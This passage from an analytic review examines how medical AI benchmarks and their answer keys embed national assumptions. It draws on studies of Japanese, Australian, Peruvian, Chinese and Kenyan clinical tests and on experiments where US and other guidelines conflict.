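The risk is greatest when developers use rubrics to train models, because each verdict then becomes part of the reward. Training on the translated chest-pain case would give a model 9 points for telling a Japanese speaker to dial a Brazilian number, and none for recommending 119. With enough such cases, the model could learn to give the wrong number. A high tau would not prevent this, because training uses each reply's score, not the models' ranking.

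### How reliable the verdicts are

To check the grader, pairs of Japanese physicians judged whether an existing reply met each localised criterion. On the 911 criteria where both physicians saw the same text, they disagreed 24.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, which is usually called moderate agreement. This disagreement rate is higher than the 17.7% of verdicts that changed between the translated and localised rubrics.

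A single flipped verdict is weak evidence of regional bias unless the criterion is also examined. The effect of the key still matters, though. Disagreements between individual physicians can go either way and tend to average out over many cases, but if the key contains a wrong phone number, every reply that gives the right one loses points.

The final group settled the physicians' disagreements to produce a reference set of 997 verdicts. The grader, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.851 (balanced F1) for agreement with that set, while the two physicians scored 0.756 for agreement with each other. The paper presents this as the grader exceeding the physicians, but the comparison is uneven because the reference set had already resolved their differences. The physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same set, though these figures are also somewhat inflated because the set is built from their own verdicts.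 The grader seems about as reliable as one physician, and not clearly better.

The physicians checked the grader's verdicts only under the localised rubric, so for the translated rubric their check covers only the 240 criteria that are the same in both. If the grader makes more mistakes with foreign criteria in awkward Japanese, some of the flipped verdicts are grading errors. A second grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave almost the same average rise on nine of the models (0.035, compared with 0.036) and matched Qwen3.8-27B on 86.0% of verdicts, which supports the average more than it supports any one verdict.

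All eight physicians who wrote or reviewed the localised criteria hold Japanese licences, so these criteria are also tied to one country. A reply that told a patient in São Paulo the right number would get no credit under them.

### Correcting the language and keeping the medicine

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also compares machine-translated medical questions with expert-reviewed versions, but its experts corrected only the translation. It has the same 1,000 items in nine languages: English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Twenty-three physicians and other medical experts, based in nine countries and regions, took part. Two bilingual experts checked each translation for accuracy, fluency and completeness.

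The definition of completeness rules out unsupported additions to the English source, so an expert who replaced a foreign drug or referral route with a local one would have broken that rule. Half of the 300 multiple-choice questions come from Spanish examinations for doctors and other health professionals entering specialist posts. On those questions, a model answering in Zulu still has to choose the option that a Spanish examiner marked correct. Two of the languages are African, but none of the experts lists an affiliation in Africa. That would be a serious obstacle to localising the medicine, though it may not be one to correcting a translation.

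The experts rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average for each quality and changed only 4.8% of the words. Even so, models' scores on the multiple-choice and logical-inference questions changed by an average of 4.9 percentage points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. Scores rose for some models and datasets and fell for others. The averages ignore the direction of each change, so random variation adds to them, and each dataset has only 75 or 150 questions per language, so the true effect of the corrections is probably smaller.

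Correcting a translation helps to show whether a low score in Thai comes from the model or from a badly worded question, but not whether the keyed answer suits a patient in Thailand. In *JHealthBench-L*, retranslating a criterion in different words changed an estimated 4% of verdicts, while adapting it to Japanese medicine changed about 21%. A benchmark that has experts correct only the language would therefore leave most of the regional mismatch in place.

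For open-ended questions, *HealMed* used GPT-5.5 to score replies from 1 to 5, partly by comparing them with a reference answer. Medical experts also scored 45 of the replies in each of three languages. Agreement between the model and the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and only 0.11 in Japanese. The model gave the Japanese replies an average of 3.93, while the experts gave them 4.68. The gap was largest for how closely a reply matched the reference answer, where the model scored the Japanese replies more than a point lower. In one example, the model took more points off than the expert did for an answer about genetic sequencing that was correct but lacked detail. The experts may have been more generous about missing detail, so the gap doesn't prove a regional difference. But a model that grades replies by how closely they match a reference answer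 will also pass on any regional assumptions in that answer.

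## Experiments on cases where national guidelines conflict

Researchers have tested which guideline a model follows by building cases only from points on which two guidelines disagree, then counting how often the model's replies match each one.

### Thirty imaging cases from Lille

Bazerbachi and colleagues built test cases from conflicting guidelines in neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain, spine and nerves. Two neuroradiologists at Lille University Hospital in France reviewed cases from their hospital and kept the situations in which at least one American society and one society elsewhere gave conflicting advice on whether, when or how to scan, or which scan to use. They then wrote 30 fictitious patient cases, each covered by an American recommendation and a conflicting one from France, the United Kingdom, Canada or a European body.

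The team tested three models from three continents in March and April 2025: OpenAI's o3, France's Mistral Large and China's DeepSeek R1. The first prompts described the patient and named no country or guideline. In a second test, the team told the models which guideline to use and ran each case once for each of its two guidelines. The table shows how many of the 30 replies followed the guideline in question.

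| Test | DeepSeek R1 | o3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline named, in English: followed the US one | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| No guideline named, in French: followed the US one | 25 | 26 | 24 |
| US guideline named | 26 (87%) | 23 (77%) | 24 (80%) |
| Non-US guideline named | 9 (30%) | 11 (37%) | 9 (30%) |
| Non-US guideline named, with web search | 15 (50%) | 24 (80%) | 19 (63%) |
| Non-US guideline named, full text attached | 26 (87%) | 27 (90%) | 24 (80%) |

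Naming the American guideline did not help, because the models already followed it in 27 cases when no guideline was named. Naming the other guideline helped a little. A model could have followed it in at most 3 cases without the name, and did so in 9 to 11 with it. In the remaining 19 to 21 cases, the model did not apply the guideline even though the user had named it.

Doctors also depart from imaging guidelines. Bazerbachi and colleagues cite a European evaluation in which adherence ranged from 58% to 86%. The models' adherence was well below that, at 30 to 37%, but they were tested only on disputed cases.

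Attaching the full text as a PDF worked best. Over both kinds of guideline, DeepSeek reached exactly 90% and Mistral 86.7%, so the paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it reports that every model exceeded 90%. Web search clearly helped o3 and Mistral, while DeepSeek's gain was small enough to be chance. The team ran the PDF and web search tests on the companies' public websites and the earlier tests through their programming interfaces, so some of the improvement could come from differences between the two versions of each model.

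Google's MedGemma 1.5, a model specialised for medicine, did no better. It followed the American guideline in 19 cases, the non-American one in none, and neither in 11. When the prompt named a non-American guideline, MedGemma followed it in one of 30 cases. MedGemma is far smaller than the other models, so this is weak evidence about medical training in general.

The cases and the ratings all came from one French hospital, but the two radiologists who rated the replies judged whether each one matched a professional society's published recommendation. A radiologist in Boston or Seoul could check the same reply against the same text. If the raters had decided which scan was best, relying on one hospital would have been a serious weakness, because radiologists used to early MRI might have marked the American CT protocol for stroke as a mistake. The two raters agreed on 93% of ratings. Local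 habit could still influence which situations they chose and how they read a borderline reply, such as one that recommends CT but mentions MRI as an alternative.

The 90% also isn't an estimate of how often models contradict local guidance in ordinary radiology, because the team excluded every situation on which guidelines agree. And because every case included an American guideline, the results can't fully separate a preference for American guidance from other explanations. If the American advice usually matched the majority view worldwide, or usually called for more imaging, a model could have followed it for that reason. Cases in which the American guideline is the outlier, or recommends fewer scans, would help distinguish these explanations.

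### The same patient in two countries

Researchers at Google used the model Gemini 3.8 Flash to build a much larger set. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* compares the US and International editions of 82 topics in *BMJ Best Practice*. The model listed the differences that would change what a doctor does and discarded differences in spelling, units or drug names. It then checked each difference again and described a patient for whom it mattered. This produced 731 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair describe the same patient, but one is set in the United States and the other in a country such as the United Kingdom, and each has its own answer key.

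One pair concerns a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes whose ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke, according to the British calculator QRISK3, is 4.5%. The US edition recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. The International edition follows NICE and recommends routinely offering one only when the risk reaches 10%. The woman should therefore start a statin in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

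Seven Gemini models answered the cases, and every prompt stated the patient's country. Each score in the table is the average share of replies that fully adhered to the answer key. The paper reports the scores in the last row and the changes between rows, and the other scores are calculated from these.

| What the model received | US cases | International cases | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and country | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 |
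| The same, plus web search | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 |
| The same, plus the matching edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 |

These scores show that the models sometimes adapt to the stated country. The two keys in a pair conflict, so a model that gave the same plan for both countries could match only one of them, and its two scores could add up to at most 100%. The actual scores add up to 127.3%, so on average the models must have changed their advice correctly in at least 27% of pairs.

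The models also often changed the vocabulary while still following American guidelines. A reply might refer to NHS pathways, tell the patient to call 999 or recommend Hartmann's solution (the British name for a common intravenous fluid) while applying an American threshold for diagnosis or treatment.

The matching edition raised International scores by 18.9 points and US scores by about 13. Most of the International improvement therefore came from having the right text, and only about 6 points came from closing the regional gap. Even with the matching edition, nearly a quarter of International replies fell short of full adherence. The length of the text may be one reason. On the study's main set of American cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.4% with the full text of the relevant topic and 96.2% with only the relevant section, but the regional tests used only full texts.

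About half of the gap remained even when the model was given the matching edition. The remaining gap seems to come mainly from the smaller Flash Lite models, since the matching edition largely closed it for most of the standard Flash models. This suggests that weaker models have trouble applying unfamiliar rules, rather than that the International cases are harder for every model, for instance because the doctor has to calculate a risk before deciding.

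Models scored lower when given the other region's edition of the guideline than when given no guideline. A hospital in Leeds that bought software with an American guideline library could therefore get worse advice than it would from the same model without the library.

### How far the two designs can be compared

| | Lille cases | Google cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the conflicts | Two neuroradiologists | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
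| Size and scope | 30 cases in one specialty | 731 pairs from 82 topics |
| Alternative to US guidance | One guideline from France, the UK, Canada or Europe | International edition, which also draws on US guidelines |
| What the prompt specified | Nothing, or a named guideline | The patient's country |
| Who marked the replies | The same two neuroradiologists | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Models tested | Three developers, early 2025 | One developer, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

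When the prompt named a guideline, the Lille models scored 40 to 57 points higher on American guidelines than on others. The Google models' gap was 11 points, but the studies differed in too many other ways to conclude that models had greatly improved. The Google prompts named a country instead of a guideline, most of the Google cases came from outside radiology, and the answer key covered a whole management plan instead of a single choice of scan.

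The International edition also makes the Google test less demanding, because it draws on American guidelines as well as British, European and Australasian ones. Where it adopts American advice, the two editions agree and there is no test case. The 731 pairs therefore probably understate how far American practice differs from that of any one country. Because the International edition covers several health systems, its answers may not suit every country outside the United States. An answer key based on England's NICE guidelines, for example, may not suit a patient in Italy.

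Gemini models found the differences, wrote the patient cases, answered the questions and marked the answers. If Gemini misread the International edition, the mistake could end up in the answer key and lower only the International scores. The automated grader matched physicians' ratings exactly in 89% of 200 cases, but those cases came from the US edition, and the team calls for separate validation of the regional set. The Lille set is small, but specialists chose its cases and marked the replies.

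Neither study measured patient outcomes. Bazerbachi and colleagues point out that a recommendation based on American guidance might sometimes lead to a better outcome than strictly following the local guideline. The results show which country's guidelines a model follows, but a hospital would need other evidence to know how much harm that does.

### Results by country in CPGBench

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* covers many more countries, but it doesn't single out recommendations that conflict. Its benchmark, CPGBench, uses 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published since 2015. For each recommendation, DeepSeek R1 wrote a conversation in which a doctor applies it. In one test, a model reads the conversation, identifies the recommendation and gives the title of its source guideline. In the other, the model replies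 to a conversation that stops just before the doctor's advice, and GPT-4o checks whether the reply contains the recommendation.

Eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 picked out 71 to 90% of the recommendations, included 22 to 63% in their own replies, and gave the correct guideline title for only 4 to 30%. Most models named guidelines from the United Kingdom, the United States and the World Health Organization more accurately than those from elsewhere. GPT-5 was best at naming titles in most regions but not in mainland China. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers are Chinese, were better trained on Chinese guidelines.

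The low scores for titles may explain why naming a guideline helped little in Lille. A model can learn that some doctors use MRI early without learning which society recommends it. Such a model can't give the French rule when asked for it.

CPGBench's results by country are weak evidence on regional bias, because the mix of specialties differs by country. Preventive medicine, for example, makes up 45% of the World Health Organization's recommendations, and the models followed recommendations in that specialty more often than in any other. Many recommendations also aren't specific to the country that issued them. One British recommendation is that a pregnant woman who has had weight-loss surgery should ask her surgical unit about vitamins. A model could easily recommend this without having learned any British guideline.

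The answer key comes from the guidelines, but 56 clinicians licensed in China checked a sample of 1,500 conversations in Chinese translation. They were instructed to judge clinical logic and not cultural fit, so their approval is not evidence that a conversation set in Germany resembles German care.

### Which country a model assumes

In Lille, asking in French reduced the number of American answers only from 27 to between 24 and 26. Language had a much larger effect in two later experiments.

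In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short questions about public rules and services, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models relied on American rules in 74.5% of replies to English questions and on Chinese rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese questions. The language of the question shifted the answers in the same direction in all seven models. Without that instruction, replies in English often stayed general or compared several countries. Multiple-choice benchmarks always require a single answer, so they may reveal a default that would be less visible in ordinary conversation.

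In the second experiment, Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model could recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care.

| Language of the prompt | Emergency room, no location given | Emergency room, patient in the United States |
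|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, so it apparently understood them. When the English prompt placed the patient in Tokyo, the rate of emergency-room recommendations fell to 7%, and for Mumbai to zero. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's habits.

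Naming the United States widened the range of rates across the six languages from 0–30% to 40–97% (right-hand column). If language mattered only as a clue to location, the rates should have become about the same. Location clearly matters, but the language of the prompt must also affect the advice in some other way. The experiment used one model and one set of symptoms, and no doctors answered the same question, so it can't show which rate is appropriate in any country.

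French may have had little effect in Lille because French radiologists read and cite a largely American literature, whereas Chinese texts about unemployment insurance are mostly about China. The three studies also used different models, and any of these differences could explain the contrast.

### Why models may favour American guidance

Bazerbachi and colleagues write that the main cause is "almost certainly" an imbalance in the text that models learn from. They infer this from indirect evidence, because developers keep that text confidential. English made up 93% of the training text of an earlier GPT model. In a study of 77 lung cancer guidelines, American research received 30.6% of the citations, and no other country's research reached 15%, even in that country's own guidelines. Bazerbachi and colleagues also suspect that the people paid to rate answers during training tend to judge them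 by American standards.

They see further support in the French and Chinese models leaning the same way as the American one. That inference is reasonable for Mistral, because some cases included a French guideline. It is weaker for DeepSeek, because none of the 30 cases included a Chinese one. DeepSeek favored American advice over British, French, Canadian or European advice, but it might still have favored Chinese advice over all of them.

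Another result from the Google study fits the explanation that models repeat the advice that appears most often in their training text. On 630 American cases for which *BMJ Best Practice* had recently changed its advice, the models often gave the old American rule. The old rule would appear more often than the new one because people have had more time to write about it, whereas a simple preference for American rules should not favour either. Some of the changes may also have come too late for the models to have learned them. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by training otherwise identical models on different mixes of text.

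### When the answer key and the model default agree

A benchmark with an American answer key cannot show that a model defaults to American guidelines. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in Japanese conversations about ten cases of stroke and related conditions. A Japanese neurosurgeon played the patient and marked the replies. In one case, the patient needed t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots. Japanese doctors give 0.6 mg per kilogram of body weight, while American and European doctors give 0.9 mg. Four models proposed the higher dose, which an American answer key would have counted as correct. The researchers treated it as a critical mistake and gave those models none of the 50 points for that part of the case.

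Two of the four models were among the nine tested in October 2025, and the other two were among the nine tested in June 2026. Average scores rose from 48.7% to 69.5% between the two groups, so general improvement didn't remove this error, although one case is too few to establish a trend. The default in this case may not be American, since three of the four models come from Chinese companies and 0.9 mg is also the standard dose in China.

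In the Lille results, each of the three models would have scored 90% on the 30 cases with an American key when the prompt named no guideline. The same replies would have scored at most 10% with the other guidelines as the key. If such cases made up 5% of a benchmark, the choice of key would change each model's total by at least 4 points, by the earlier formula $d\,(p-r)$. The American result alone would give no sign that the models followed a foreign guideline only about a third of the time when the prompt named one.

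A benchmark with an American answer key can also understate how much web search helps in other regions. In the Google study, search raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points on the main set of 3,200 cases, all from US editions, but by 4.2 points on the International cases in the regional set. A developer who tested search only on the main set might conclude that it wasn't worth using and switch it off for British patients as well.

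## Whether results carry over from one country to another

The Lille and Google experiments tested models only where two guidelines conflict. A hospital also needs to know how well a model handles the rules of the hospital's own country in general, and whether a good score on another country's test predicts this. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) gives detailed results for Australia. Epstein, a general practitioner in Melbourne, wrote 142 questions about Australian rules, each with one answer that a program can check exactly, and put them to 28 models between July and October 2026. The prompt told the models to follow Australian rules and not another country's practice, so the test measures how well they answer by Australian rules when told to, not which country's rules they use by default.

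### Australian rules

GPT-6 Astra Pro came first with 92.7%, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 51.5%. Scores also depended on the type of rule.

| Type of rule | Questions scored | Correct answers, all models together |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for prescribing subsidised drugs | 24 | 56.0% |
| Billing Medicare, Australia's public insurance scheme | 52 | 64.8% |
| Doctors' legal and professional duties | 13 | 77.7% |
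| Recognising urgent cases | 20 | 79.3% |
| Immunisation and screening | 28 | 87.6% |

Models did worst on subsidies and billing, which differ by country, and better on emergencies and vaccination, where countries share more of the underlying medicine. Each type has few questions, but the two lowest scores are clearly below the two highest. Epstein scored another five questions separately because the guideline gives no instruction on them, and the models still gave an instruction in 82% of their replies to those questions.

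To find out why models failed, Epstein asked every question a second time with the relevant clause of the rule attached. In the main comparison, there were 791 cases in which a model answered wrongly in at least one of the two runs. In 684 of them (86%), the model was wrong without the clause and right with it. In 81 it was wrong both times, and in the other 26 it was right without the clause and wrong with it. Some clauses contain the answer word for word, which makes the second run partly a reading test. On questions where the clause didn't state the key value word for word, the share of cases that were wrong without the clause and right with it was still 81%.

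Most of these failures therefore came from missing knowledge rather than faulty reasoning. Epstein supplied the right clause, which software in a clinic would have to find itself. But all ten models tested in July improved, to between 84% and 95%, when they could search the web instead. They improved even on questions chosen because the easiest answer to find online was outdated or foreign.

Epstein also tried to trace the source of the 571 wrong answers in the July run, and could classify 153 of them. About 66% of those gave an outdated Australian rule, 22% gave another country's rule, and 12% gave a value that matched no rule. Answers confirmed to follow another country's rule therefore make up only about 6% of all 571, but the true share could be much higher, because an old Australian rule is probably easier to identify than a rule from one of many other countries.

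One question asks for an antibiotic dose from the Australian guideline on middle-ear infections in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children. Eight of the 28 models instead gave the dose that another country's guidance recommends. When given the Australian guideline, 27 of the 28 answered correctly. On a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, all 28 were wrong, and 25 of them gave the previous Australian recommendation.

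No doctors took the test, so nobody knows whether 56% on drug subsidies is worse than an Australian GP would do from memory. Epstein also deliberately included many rules that are easy to get wrong. The gap between 92.7% on this test and the 99% that models reach on American examination questions therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy models lose because the questions are Australian.

### An outdated local answer key

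Acute rheumatic fever can follow a throat infection and damage the heart, so patients take antibiotics for years to prevent another attack. One of Epstein's questions is how long, at minimum, an Aboriginal teenager who has had one episode and has no heart disease should take them. The answer key gave ten years or until age 21, based on a 2017 review. The Australian guideline had changed this in 2020 to five years after the last episode or until age 21, whichever is longer.

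The answer key contained the 2017 answer, so 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer, while eight were marked right for giving the old one. The mistake also affected the analysis of the July errors, where six correct answers had been counted as another country's rule, falsely suggesting that the models favoured foreign medicine.

Epstein found and corrected the error in October 2026. The benchmark had an automatic check for outdated answers, but it only confirmed that the quoted sentence was still in its source, and the 2017 review presumably still contained it. The correction moved each model's score by 0.7 points, but small errors could still change the study's main conclusion, which depends on whether the best model clearly falls short of 95%. The result is undecided, but it would become a failure if the answer key was wrong for two of the answers GPT-6 Astra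 Pro was marked as getting right.

Writing a benchmark locally removes foreign assumptions but doesn't make the answer key correct. A single doctor wrote every answer in this benchmark, and no other clinician has reviewed them yet, though Epstein plans a review by two other GPs. A second Australian doctor who knew the 2020 guideline could have caught this mistake. Adding local reviewers therefore helps with errors of this kind, but not with assumptions that all local doctors share.

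Agreement among models cannot replace that review. Most models were right about rheumatic fever when the answer key was wrong, but on one billing question, eight of nine models agreed on an answer that the official source contradicts.

### Examinations and cases from other countries

National examinations are the easiest way to build a local test, because an official body has already set the answers. In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks from 22 countries, including thirteen from the United States and eight from China. Among the 39 are licensing examinations from Spain, Sweden, South Korea and China, and AfriMed-QA, a set of 15,275 English-language questions from 621 contributors connected with African medical schools. Da Silva, Roeder and colleagues (2026) have since tested language models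 on Brazil's national examination for medical graduates, in *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination*.

Carrillo-Larco, Lovón Melgarejo and colleagues (2025), in *PeruMedQA*, collected 8,380 questions from the exams that Peruvian doctors take to enter specialist training. They cite earlier studies in which models that did well on American questions did worse on Brazilian and African ones. They tested ten open medical models, most of them small enough to run on modest computers. Most of the small models answered fewer than half the questions correctly. The strongest model, Google's MedGemma 27B, scored 76.1% in radiology and 89.3% in psychiatry.

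The table compares the Australian and Peruvian tests with two Chinese benchmarks described earlier.

| Test | Results | Why they can't be set against an American score |
|---|---|---|
| AusClinBench, Australia | 51.5–92.7% of answers correct | Favours rules that are easy to get wrong |
| PeruMedQA, Peru | 76.1% in radiology and 89.3% in psychiatry for MedGemma 27B | Only open medical models took part |
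| ClinConsensus, China | 39.6–52.1% of criteria met | Cases that earlier models found easy were removed |
| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, China | 0.975–0.997 on guideline knowledge, 0.182–0.447 on real-world scenarios | Also scores how well a reply matches evidence to the patient |

The ClinConsensus scores are low partly because Zheng and colleagues first ran three models on the candidate cases and dropped cases with scores above 50%, so the scores don't necessarily mean that models know little about Chinese practice. Chinese hospital doctors also answered 285 of the cases, and other doctors marked their replies. The replies met 34% of the criteria, less than those of any of the 11 models. The model that graded the AI replies was stricter than human graders, so the models' real lead over the doctors may be larger. As on HealthBench Professional,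 part of that lead may come from longer replies.

Models developed in China did not have a decisive advantage. On the main measure, which gives credit only to replies that meet at least 10 of a case's 30 criteria, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 32.9% and China's Baichuan M3 came second with 27.8%. The grader was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which might have favoured a model from the same company. Two of the top three models were the same under a different grader trained on Chinese physicians' decisions.

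The last row of the table complicates the Australian finding that supplying the rule fixes most failures. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, ten models recalled Chinese guidelines almost perfectly, yet did badly at applying evidence to realistic patients. They scored an average of 0.770 for picking out relevant clinical information, but only 0.160 for formulating recommendations. Each Australian question depends on a single rule, so a model that has the rule has nearly everything it needs. A patient with several conditions may need several rules that conflict, and attaching the local guideline would probably help less.

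### Other reasons for a lower score abroad

Scores can vary widely for reasons other than country. MedGemma's scores in radiology and psychiatry differed by 13 points within one examination system and one language. Gong and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% when models talked with a patient over several turns. If an American test used written cases and a Kenyan one used conversations, the resulting difference in scores could be mistaken for a large regional effect.

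A comparison with doctors can help to separate difficulty from other causes. Let $M$ be a model's score and $H$ the score of doctors on the same cases, each measured at home and abroad. The model's extra loss is

$$D=(M_{\text{home}}-M_{\text{abroad}})-(H_{\text{home}}-H_{\text{abroad}}).$$

Suppose a model scores 90% on one country's examination and 80% on another's, while each country's own doctors average 75% and 65%. Both scores fall by 10 points, so $D$, the model's drop minus the doctors' drop, is zero, and the second examination is probably just harder. If the doctors had averaged 75% in both countries, $D$ would be 10 points, and difficulty would be a less likely explanation. This comparison assumes that doctors in the two countries are similarly skilled, and it isn't possible for most national tests because they have no doctors' scores.

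Even a large $D$ could come from a model's weakness in the test's language. AfriMed-QA partly avoids this problem because its questions are in English, though its contributors may still use local expressions. A test from a region where malaria is common also asks about different diseases.

Exposure to the test questions during training is harder to rule out. Developers train models on large amounts of online text, which may include published examination questions with their answers. American questions have circulated online for years, so a high American score may partly reflect memorized answers. The model would then do worse on unfamiliar questions from any country, including the United States.

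In the Peruvian study, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues gave a small model, MedGemma 4B, extra training on questions from the 2018 to 2024 examinations and kept the 2025 questions for testing. The retrained model beat the much larger MedGemma 27B on three examinations, by one or two points each. Because it had trained on questions from all three of those years, the results can't show whether it had learned Peruvian medicine, Spanish examination style or the answers themselves.

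Regional content can also lower a model's score for good reason. The Chinese licensing questions in Gong and colleagues' review cover both traditional Chinese medicine and Western medicine. Doctors licensed in China must know both, so a model that loses marks because it doesn't know traditional medicine has a gap in its knowledge, and the lower score isn't due to bias in the answer key.

The wrong answers themselves are better evidence of why a model's score dropped than the size of the drop. If a model gives exactly the antibiotic dose in another country's guideline, as eight models did in the Australian test, foreign guidance is a likely source of the error. The Google researchers' paired US and International cases are also better evidence of the cause than two unrelated examinations, because the patient stays the same.

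### AI systems in new places

Studies of AI in clinics test whether a system still works after it moves to a new site. They are only indirect evidence about benchmarks, because they evaluate the system and not the answer key. For example, a system can fail in a new hospital because the scanner is different, even if every country would accept the same diagnosis as correct.

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) is the largest collection of such studies. It reviews 171 studies, covering 209,772 patients, of AI systems that were approved or already in clinical use. Most of the systems worked from images or other diagnostic tests, and the search for studies ended in January 2024, so the results may not apply to today's chatbots. The review compares average accuracies with t-tests rather than a formal meta-analysis, which would give larger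 studies more weight.

| Where the system was tested | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as its development | 82.9% | 77.3% | 5.6 |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | −2.2 |

By the formula above, $D$ is 8.8 minus 1.0, or 7.8 points. The clinicians' accuracy hardly changed, so harder cases are unlikely to explain most of the AI systems' drop in accuracy. This is stronger evidence of a transfer problem than a lower examination score alone, though the two rows come from different studies with different diseases and systems.

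The figures don't isolate the effect of country, because a system moved from one Chinese city to another would count as being in a new place. The review also tested each row separately. AI's lead was statistically significant in the first row and the difference in the second was not (P = 0.45), but this doesn't establish that AI's lead differed between the rows. The second row includes few studies, so its test could miss a real advantage for either side.

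The review's optimistic reading of poorer countries has the same weakness. In lower-middle-income countries, AI systems averaged 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%. The review describes their performance as comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. But a 5.5-point deficit that might be due to chance is not evidence of equal performance, and these countries supplied only 4.9% of the patient groups, or about eight studies, while low-income countries supplied none.

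### Primary care in Kenya

Researchers in Kenya have studied the use of a language model in ordinary clinics, which is closer to what medical chatbot benchmarks are meant to predict. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and treat patients without a doctor present. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns advice.

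According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda rated outputs from an early version of the tool on a scale of 1 to 5. Advice had to be locally appropriate to get the top score, and a treatment plan that didn't suit local practice could get the lowest.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, then had an independent panel of physicians examine the early version in more detail by reviewing 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The advice fully or mostly followed local guidelines in 99% of cases. This looks far better than the Lille results, probably because the Lille cases covered only points of conflict, while Penda's patients mostly had coughs, stomach complaints and other common problems that countries treat in similar ways.

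The reviewers still found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), but described only three of these as culturally or contextually inappropriate. The most common problems were unsuitable medication (54 records) and missing an important possible diagnosis (37 records). Some of the medication errors may have had a regional element, but most of the harm seems to have come from mistakes that would matter in any country.

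A few errors clearly depended on local context. The model flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, but Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air is thinner and healthy people have lower readings. A rubric written by doctors at sea level might give credit for that warning. In another record, the officer had written "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model interpreted it as female genital circumcision.

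### The Kenyan trial

In a randomised trial of a later version of the tool, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The developers had written the tool's instructions to match Kenyan treatment guidelines. Six Kenyan family physicians judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

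| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no significant effect. The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other group, while another clinic had 90 and 585.

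The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The team had designed it to detect a halving of failures, and detecting a smaller change would take far more patients. Officers also didn't always take the advice, and advice they ignore can't help patients, however well it is localised. Among 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts, reviewers rated about 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 19.5% in full.

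The result also does not show that AI works less well in Kenya than elsewhere, because the trial had no comparison group in another country. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, which left less room for improvement, and newer models now outperform GPT-4o.

The trial is more informative about the limits of expert ratings. In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with AI had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, treatment plan and notes. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics also linked a nearly identical tool to better notes and fewer errors. Yet the trial found no clear difference in treatment failure. A rubric written entirely by Kenyan doctors could therefore avoid foreign assumptions and still predict poorly whether patients recover.

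### Benchmark scores and clinical performance

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, examined how well benchmark scores predict performance on clinical tasks in general. They compared 702 results for 85 language models, taken from 168 studies, with the models' benchmark scores. They used Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two measures rank models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. MedQA, the American examination set, had the highest rho of the 15 benchmarks, at 0.59. The medical benchmarks agreed more closely with one another, with an average rho of 0.79.

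A rho of 0.59 means that the benchmark ranking accounts for about a third of the variation in the clinical ranking. Some of the rest is noise, because the average clinical task compared fewer than four models. However, many of these tasks were only loosely clinical. About 66% of the results came from multiple-choice questions, and 16% from specialist board examinations, which closely resemble MedQA. MedQA predicted performance less well on written patient cases and on questions that patients commonly ask.

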